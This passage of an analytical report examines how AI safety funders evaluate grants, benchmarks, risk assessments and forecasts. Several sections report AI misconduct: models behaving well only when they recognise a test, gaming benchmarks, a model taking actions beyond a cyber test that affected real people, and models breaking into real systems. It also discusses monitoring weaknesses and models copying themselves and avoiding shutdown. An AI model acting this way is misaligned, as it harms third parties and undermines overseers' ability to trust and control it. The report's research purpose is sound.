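| ControlAI: 250 members of parliaments outside the US sign its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| AI Safety Camp: recognized safety groups adopt two of its projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| Transluce: two AI companies or government institutes report using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |
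| GPAI Policy Lab: one recognized body uses or cites its work on verifying AI training | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | $154,000 |
| Timaeus: two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | $196,000 |
| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |

The last column cannot be used to rank the proposals, because a parliamentarian's signature and a new safety test are worth different amounts, and FutureSearch warns against reading the results that way. Timaeus's funding had grown enormously, but the forecast gave slightly less than an even chance that two outside groups would use its new methods within about two and a half years.

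The forecasts have a fixed date and public criteria, so anyone can check them at the start of 2029, but the results will be a weak test. The forecasts imply about six successes among the 18 projects if the donor gives nothing, and between eight and nine if the donor fully funds them all. Chance alone could easily produce anything from three to nine successes in the first case. Each project will also have only one funding history, so nobody will see what would have happened at the other two funding levels. The differences between levels, which a donor most needs to know, will therefore remain unchecked. A large donor could test them by randomly choosing which of several similar proposals to fund.

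FutureSearch also gave three of the questions to an ordinary AI agent. For ControlAI with no donation, the agent forecast 55 percent and FutureSearch 39, because the agent accepted the group's own count of its supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, the agent forecast 28 percent and FutureSearch 11, partly because the agent found favorable facts that FutureSearch had missed. For 11 of the 18 proposals, the predicted effect of full funding is no larger than these gaps of 16 and 17 points. Until the forecasts have a track record, they are mainly useful to a donor for finding questions to ask an applicant.

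### Paying for success afterwards

Retroactive funding means paying for work after it has proved useful. One version uses impact certificates, which are shares in the credit for a project. An investor might give a project $10,000 in return for its certificates. If the project succeeds, a large funder later buys them for, say, $150,000. An investor who thinks this has a 10 percent chance of happening would value the certificates at $15,000 on average, which is more than the $10,000 investment. People who are good at spotting projects that will succeed would earn money and could back more of them.

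Manifund started as an attempt to build such a market. Its first trial offered small grants for forecasting projects, and the organizers had to wait six months before anyone could judge the results. *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund's account of the effort, still calls the idea the best known way to coordinate giving on a large scale, but says small trials were not worth the complication. Nobody signed up when one of the organizers offered a session on the subject at a conference in 2026.

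The later buyer of a certificate for prevention research can see whether people use a tool, but still cannot see whether it prevented a catastrophe. Investors would therefore try to predict what the buyer will like. They would also profit from successes without paying for any harm, because a certificate's price cannot fall below zero.

The SFF's speculation grants are a milder version. Speculators pay for projects early, and the SFF judges their choices after the main round. A commenter on Manifund's Timaeus calculation suggested a similar scheme, in which a large funder's grant would repay the project's first supporters. The scheme would stop small funders from holding back when they expect a bigger one to pay. But it would also reward them for guessing what Coefficient Giving will approve, which would make follow-on funding even weaker evidence of quality.

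### Part-time or full-time judges

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving advertised for more grantmakers and said that hiring one fewer would usually leave millions of dollars unused for another year. The writer Scott Alexander, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists as a recommender, found this hard to understand, because he could name five organizations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The SFF hires people like him for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars using common sense. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do the same, or it does harm and the SFF should stop.

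A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that a good organization can still have a funding gap. It may want a wider range of donors, its next project may be less valuable than other uses of the money, or staff may not have had time to look at it again. The grantmaker also expected the new employees to spend most of their time planning and finding founders for organizations that do not exist yet. This work takes much longer than answering applications, which is nearly all the SFF does.

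This is a good answer to Alexander's dilemma, because the two funders do partly different jobs. A part-time judge can probably tell that a well-known group is competent and short of money. Deciding in a few weeks what organization the field lacks and who should run it is much harder. But the reply does not show that full-time staff are better at judging ordinary applications. It also raises another problem, because the grantmaker knew of private information that counted against some of the SFF's grantees. If the recommenders did not have that information, they made worse decisions than they needed to, and a reader sensibly suggested that Coefficient Giving share more of what it knows.

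The part-time judges' main weakness is lack of time. In an early round, a panel of six gave away $9.6 million, and one of the recommenders wrote that some applicants had received six- or seven-figure grants after remarkably little investigation. The recommenders often relied on impressions they already had, which helped applicants they knew. The same recommender proposed hiring assistants to investigate every applicant before the panel started, which would cost little compared with the grants.

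Manifund argues for part-time judges on the grounds that people fund their best ideas first, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. That is plausible when professionals have more money than time. Habryka goes further and doubts that grantmaking should be a full-time profession, because people who only make grants stop learning from their own work. He has since started Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of the S-process and pays evaluators 2 percent of the money they direct. Mowshowitz reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that it expected to give about $20 million in its first round. The fee pays for the evaluators' time, but they earn it when a funder follows their advice, whether or not the project later succeeds.

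Neither Coefficient Giving nor the SFF has compared its results with the other's. Many organizations have received money from both, but they are little help in judging which funder chooses better. Projects on which the two disagreed would be more informative. Reviewers could take projects that the SFF funded after Coefficient Giving's staff had turned them down and, without being told who had decided what, check after two or three years whether anyone outside the project was using the work.

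## Government and industry programs for alignment research

A private donor can fund an alignment researcher after a few conversations, but public agencies usually publish a call for proposals, ask experts to compare the applications, and agree on milestones with the winners. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, follows this process in its Alignment Project. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund high-risk research, gives the director of its Safeguarded AI program more freedom. Several AI companies also fund outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, now manages.

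| | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £27 million | £59 million | More than $10 million |
| Start | July 2025 | Mid-2024 | Late 2023 |
| Who pays | Governments, AI companies and charities | British government | Four AI companies and several philanthropists |
| Who decides | UK AISI, with expert reviewers and a moderation board | The program director, backed by ARIA's executives | Reviewers whom the fund has not named |

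### How the Alignment Project chose 60 grants

UK AISI opened its first call on July 30, 2025. It offered up to £1 million per project and sometimes more, according to the government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes what happened next:

1. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. UK AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101.
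3. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their theory of change, work plan and budget.
4. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the second step, before the in-depth review. Experts reviewed about one in eight applications, and more than half of those succeeded, so the quality of the portfolio depends heavily on the first reading. UK AISI could check that reading by including 20 randomly chosen rejected applications in the next expert review, without identifying them, and seeing how many the panel would fund.

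None of the five criteria covers counterfactual impact. It may still be high for some winners, such as the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. They might never have worked on alignment without an open call.

UK AISI also funded Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to test a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts an AI model during training. The optimizer's behavior should follow a known probability distribution, which would make the results of training easier to predict. Within a few years, UK AISI can learn whether the optimizer works on large models and whether the predictions hold. The researchers will also study whether trainers can use it to steer a model toward safer behavior. UK AISI will still have to guess whether that would work in a system far more capable than today's.

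The Alignment Project began with £15 million. By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes the £27 million as the total available, while the project's website gives it as the amount awarded in the first round. If the website is right, the average grant was about £450,000. UK AISI planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026.

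The program has closer ties to the private funders than its rules suggest, so its panel's approval may not be fully independent of their opinions. Anthropic and Microsoft also support the program, and Geoffrey Irving, whose new organization won Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant, was UK AISI's chief scientist when the program began.

### ARIA cancels a call

In Safeguarded AI's ambitious original theory of change, ARIA would show that AI could do valuable work in places such as power grids under mathematical safety guarantees. Governments and companies would then agree that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against those guarantees.

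ARIA set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a machine-learning team that would adapt AI models to this work in 2026 and 2027. It asked applicants to propose technical milestones, which the winner and ARIA's staff would agree on at the start of the project. The team would then file short quarterly reports on progress and costs.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program director, explains why ARIA never picked a team. Each leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought ordinary commercial models would soon acquire most of the skills the team was meant to develop. Close to the application deadline, he told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

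ARIA wants its programs to produce things that are unlikely to happen without it, and Dalrymple concluded that this part no longer met that standard. Few funders in any field cancel a project for that reason before spending the money. The forecast has held up well so far. By May 2026, an AI model had rebuilt 16,000 lines of scientific software on its own, a job that would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

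In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised program thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that the £18 million went to tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs about software and machines. She also abandons the original route to safety because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he has become an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids but let the first-round projects finish. A new call, open until July 1, 2026, offered money to teams that build and verify security-critical components and to other teams that attack them.

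The second group is a good idea, because an attacker can find a weakness the builders never thought to specify. But the change of aim also made the program easier to judge. ARIA now looks for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and their value is much easier to estimate than a fall in the risk from AI. Ammann counts the program as a success in the narrow sense if it produces convincing demonstrations by the end of 2027. She expects other people to build the most important applications after that, when ARIA is no longer running the program.

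### A fund paid for by AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, the SFF's main donor. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, managed the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies founded, took over. This made the fund somewhat less independent of the companies whose products its grantees study.

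Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that together received more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The announcement mentions a rigorous review but gives no criteria, reviewers or milestones, so outsiders can check less of the fund's process than of either British program's.

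At least seven of the 11 titles describe tests or measurements, such as a comparison of people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI. Companies can use the results quickly. Such tests are also a comfortable choice for an industry fund because they rarely challenge the decision to build a model. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent obstacles.

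### Proofs and adopted tools

A theorem is the most certain result these funders can get during a project. A researcher writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must do, and a proof that the program always does it. A small piece of trusted software then checks every step of the proof. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs. A proof covers all of them, whereas a million tests would cover one in 18 trillion. Dalrymple argues that this also makes proofs harder for an AI system to cheat on than ordinary tests.

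But the proof is only as useful as the specification. If a team proves that a firewall never accepts messages from a list of known attackers' addresses, an attacker with a new address could still get in, even if the proof is flawless. Ammann recognizes this problem and funds work to help people write and inspect specifications. The problem is much worse for alignment, because nobody has a precise specification of an AI system that respects human intentions.

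Funders can also count the developers who adopt a tool. Adoption is better evidence than a published paper because it takes developers time, but they may adopt a tool for reasons other than safety. Dalrymple expects AI companies to want ARIA's toolkit because it gives them difficult new tasks for training their models, which he calls a win for both sides. Training on these tasks would also make the models better at reasoning in general, so ARIA could see wide adoption without knowing whether the toolkit had done more for safety or for capability.

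### What safety benchmarks measured in 2024

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Safety benchmarks appeal to funders as a proxy measure because they give a score in hours. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such scores mostly reflected a model's general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

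They analyzed 27 base models and 26 chat models, the versions trained to follow instructions. First they gathered each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best separated the models. For the chat models, this single number captured about 71 percent of the variation in all 12 tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

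correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists rank five models in the same order except that two neighbors swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90 percent.

These are some of the results for chat models, scored so that a higher result always means safer behavior:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
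|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 89% | 92% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% | 80% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% | 34% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% | −32% |
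| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% | −67% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first four benchmarks looked like capability tests too. More capable models did worse on the last two. The Brier score, which Prieto used to judge grantmakers' forecasts, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across models, while a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20 percent.

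A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since people are better off if larger models repeat fewer misconceptions. But a funder can't credit safety research with an improvement that would have come anyway. Suppose each extra point of capability usually adds 4 points on a truthfulness test. If a new model gains 3 points of capability and 14 on the test, the funder should have expected 12 of those 14 points, and only the other 2 could be due to the safety method.

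The sample was small, which matters most for correlations near 40 percent, the threshold below which Ren and colleagues called a correlation low. With 26 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for Discrim-Eval's correlation runs from roughly −10 to 65 percent. The study also compared different models. A funder testing a method can avoid most of this problem by comparing the same model with and without the method.

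### Models that recognize a test

The models in that study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are far behind today's, so the correlations may no longer hold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught newer models to game the benchmarks.

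A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of real tasks but recognizes half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate of misbehavior is 10 percent. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognizes 90 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 2 percent, and a funder would see a fivefold improvement even though real behavior had not changed.

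UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested, a distinction that matters to funders of alignment research.

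### METR's review of a low-risk claim

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its own models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic's previous rating was "very low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker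 than outsiders could tell.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement with Anthropic might deserve some suspicion under those terms, but their criticism is easier to trust because the company had reason to dislike it.

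The reason for the low risk matters a great deal to a funder. Roughly:

chance of catastrophe = m × c × s

Here m is the chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, c is the chance that it would be capable of succeeding if nobody stopped it, and s is the chance that safeguards would fail. Alignment research is meant to lower m. These numbers are invented:

| | m | c | s | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
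|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models, research useless | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Weak models, research halves m | 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.005% |
| Strong models, research useless | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Strong models, research halves m | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |

When models are weak, a year without disaster is almost certain whether or not the research works, so it should barely change a funder's assessment of the research. The same research would matter a great deal once models were strong. If it were useless, the risk would then rise 500-fold, with no warning in the earlier record.

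A reassuring assessment has a similar weakness if its methods might miss the danger. Suppose a funder is 70 percent sure that the risk is low, and an assessor would report "low" 95 percent of the time if the risk is low and 80 percent of the time if it is high. A "low" report then raises the funder's confidence only to 73 percent. If the assessor would report "low" in only 20 percent of high-risk cases, the same report would raise it to 92 percent.

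An absence of known incidents is only as informative as the search for them. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The scan had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that staff found only in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That result is real evidence, unlike the lack of known incidents between January and July.

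Models' limited ability may also not protect against catastrophe for long. In November, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's assessment, which covers AI systems that automate AI research, this time with extensive access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

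A funder who wants to know whether alignment methods work needs tests whose results cannot be explained by the model's weak capabilities. For example, one team could secretly train a model to pursue a harmful goal, and another could use the method to look for it. Because the first team knows the goal, the funder can count how often the method finds it. The test would still not show whether a harmful goal that arose by accident would be as easy to find.

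### Milestones, panels and open questions

Agencies have good reasons for their rules. An open call reaches people grantmakers don't know, and published criteria let taxpayers see what the money is for. Milestones let an agency stop paying a team that falls behind, as HHS did with VaxGen, without proving that the whole idea was bad. UK AISI argues that alignment needs many disciplines, and its first grants cover mathematics, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. A few staff relying on their own contacts would probably have found fewer applicants from those fields.

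The objection is that these rules favor work that is easy to specify. A team that offers a benchmark of 1,000 questions by March can promise a date, a budget and a finished product. A researcher looking for a way to tell an honest model from one that only behaves well when tested can't list milestones in advance, because each depends on the results of the last. The second project is likely to score worse on feasibility, even if the field needs it more. Cotra's description of loss of control as an open scientific problem supports this concern, because she wants investigators to invent hypotheses and look for creative ways to test them, which is hard to schedule by the quarter. Goodhart's law makes this worse once researchers learn which kinds of milestones win grants.

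The 60 Alignment Project awards count somewhat against the objection that funders favor work with a clear product over vague but important ideas, since they include theoretical work with no obvious product. The AI Safety Fund's list is more consistent with the objection. But nobody outside UK AISI can tell how many vague but important ideas were among the 700 early rejections.

ARIA's canceled call shows a more basic limit of milestones. Had the machine-learning team started in January 2026, it could have met every target on time and within budget, and filed excellent quarterly reports, while commercial models made its work unnecessary. ARIA avoided this because its director was following progress outside the program and had the authority to act on it. That discretion carries a risk, since the decision rested on one person's forecast and a few conversations. An agency could keep both milestones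 and this discretion by asking once a year, in a separate review, whether it would still fund the project if the team were applying today.

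## Forecasting tournaments and peer review: how well experts judge what cannot yet be checked

ARIA dropped an £18 million call largely because its program director forecast that commercial AI would soon do the work. UK AISI rejected about 700 proposals on a first reading, and DHS based its bioterrorism assessments on probabilities from experts. Researchers have tested judgments like these in two main ways. In forecasting tournaments, they collect people's probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known. In studies of peer review, they compare reviewers' scores with each other and with what the grants later produced.

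### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts, mostly specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the stages:

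1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed them with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise.
3. The organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. The merged groups read the forecasts and arguments of other groups and made their final changes.

The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do this for questions about 2100, so on some questions they also paid people for predicting what other participants would say. They offered money for persuading others too.

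These are median final forecasts for the period up to 2100:

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% |
| Any other pathogen does so | 8.14% | 3.62% |

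A funder's decision can depend on whether it believes the experts or the superforecasters. Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, modeled whether speeding up science does more good than harm if it also brings engineered pandemics closer. He estimated that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' did. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the experts' figures and values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth far more than that for faster science to be a bad idea.

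The experts were not a neutral sample of their fields. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and the movement's members tend to worry about extinction. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those who took the subject most seriously.

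Estimates of small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when it used percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would sway experts and superforecasters less, which is likely, but the tournament did not test this. Even a thousandth of that effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

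### Four months of argument

Debate barely changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe, rather than weighing evidence impartially, especially when they don't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

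Some of the stubbornness may have come from the format. One participant lost motivation because everything took so long. A single pandemic forecast took 90 minutes, and replies often came more than a week later, when the participant had forgotten the details.

The institute later ran a smaller project that makes this explanation less convincing. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described the project in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. By the end, they understood each other's arguments well but still disagreed.

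They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Learning the answer to the best question they found would, on average, narrow the 25-point gap by about one percentage point. One candidate was a finding by an independent evaluator that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this a 1 percent chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent, which is still far below the other side's estimate.

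The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the skeptics gave 30 percent. Much of the dispute was about timing, which still matters to a funder deciding how much to spend this decade.

### What happened to the short-term questions

By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

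| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent.

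On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. That may be partly why the two groups' overall accuracy was almost the same.

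Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants, on average, failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, though it did not beat the trend either. A funder with ten advisers should therefore average their forecasts instead of relying on the adviser who seems wisest, and compare that average with an extension of the current trend.

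The organizers had hoped to use accuracy on near-term forecasts to learn whose views on catastrophe to trust. But the most accurate participants were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate, and every correlation between accuracy and worry was close to zero.

With 38 questions, luck could hide a real difference in skill. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares an imaginary forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always 10 percentage points off. If the true probabilities are all 50 percent, the arithmetic is simple:

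1. Being 10 points off costs 0.1², or 0.01, per question in the average Brier score.
2. Luck moves the difference between the two scores by about 0.1 per question, so over n questions it adds up to 0.1√n.
3. The better forecaster's expected lead is 0.01n. Divided by the luck, that is 0.1√n standard deviations.
4. Over 100 questions the lead is one standard deviation, so the worse forecaster wins 16 percent of the time. Over 400 questions it is two, and the worse forecaster wins 2 percent of the time.

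Over 38 questions, the worse forecaster would score better about 27 percent of the time, so the fact that the tournament found no correlation does not prove that short-term accuracy is irrelevant to long-term judgment. But neither side can yet cite its record as a reason to believe its view of extinction.

### Forecasts of AI since 2025

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has since scored 18 months of newer AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

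Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but the score had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

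Todd chose which forecasts to discuss. Most of the misses have the same cause, since faster AI progress raises both benchmark scores and revenue. A dozen such misses are therefore closer to one large error than to twelve independent ones. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Other reviews are less critical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) covered 69 resolved questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and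 there was no overall bias across the questions.

Averaging more forecasters would not have removed the errors Todd found, because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. This is a particular problem for AI safety funders, because the people with the best general record did worst on the subject these funders most need to understand. However, trusting specialists instead would have produced bad forecasts on climate technology.

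*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions but, like humans, have underestimated AI. Funders also need forecasts of counterfactual impact, which are harder. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on if-then questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using a computer strategy game to study such questions, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

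### Rare and distant events

For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) searched past forecasting exercises for evidence that people can forecast ten or more years ahead, and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that a funder could learn very little from most of them.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or several ordinary ones. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was more useful because it was precise enough to compare with the actual level, about 369. Few forecasts, even precise ones, came with the probabilities needed to measure calibration. Muehlhauser also found that researchers rarely had a simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so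 they could not tell hard predictions from easy ones. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard.

Tetlock's own research avoids most of these faults, but it mostly covers short-range forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, which made superforecasters famous, asked mainly about events one to six months away. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts included questions up to 25 years ahead, but when he published it in 2005, he could report mostly on those three to five years ahead. At that range, accuracy had fallen toward chance, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from how people usually cite the study.

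In 2023, once the longer-range forecasts could be checked, Tetlock and colleagues reported on judgments that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So some long-range expertise is real, but the evidence for it comes from a subject that changes slowly and has a history to learn from. An AI takeover has no such history.

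Success on short-term questions may also fail to carry over to unprecedented disasters, because forecasting them takes a different skill. Superforecasters usually start with how often similar events have happened and adjust from there, and they improve by finding out that they were wrong. Forecasters of an unprecedented disaster have no past frequency to start with and get no feedback.

The extinction forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives to 2100, and the scores would then barely separate the two groups. The experts' forecast of 6 percent would get a Brier score of 0.0036, and the superforecasters' 1 percent would get 0.0001. A forecaster could gain the same 0.0035 on a single ordinary event by saying 50.35 percent instead of 50.

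In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers cannot yet be checked. It rewards people for predicting the judgments of other skilled forecasters, which gives them a reason to think carefully now. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. That would support the superforecasters' view if people who predict their colleagues well also predict events well, but nobody has been able to check this for extinction. The method also rewards participants for repeating any mistake their colleagues share.

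### How far reviewers agree

Most research money depends on peer review, in which specialists read a proposal and score it. In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon had new reviewers score 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged, half of which it had funded. The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half for a coin toss. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about equally on its merits and on which reviewers happened to read it.

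A later study found even less agreement. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH review panels and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real cancer research applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different applications. But NIH had eventually funded all 25, 16 of them at the first attempt, so the panels saw no really bad proposals. Reviewers may still be able to recognize those, even if they can't rank the good ones.

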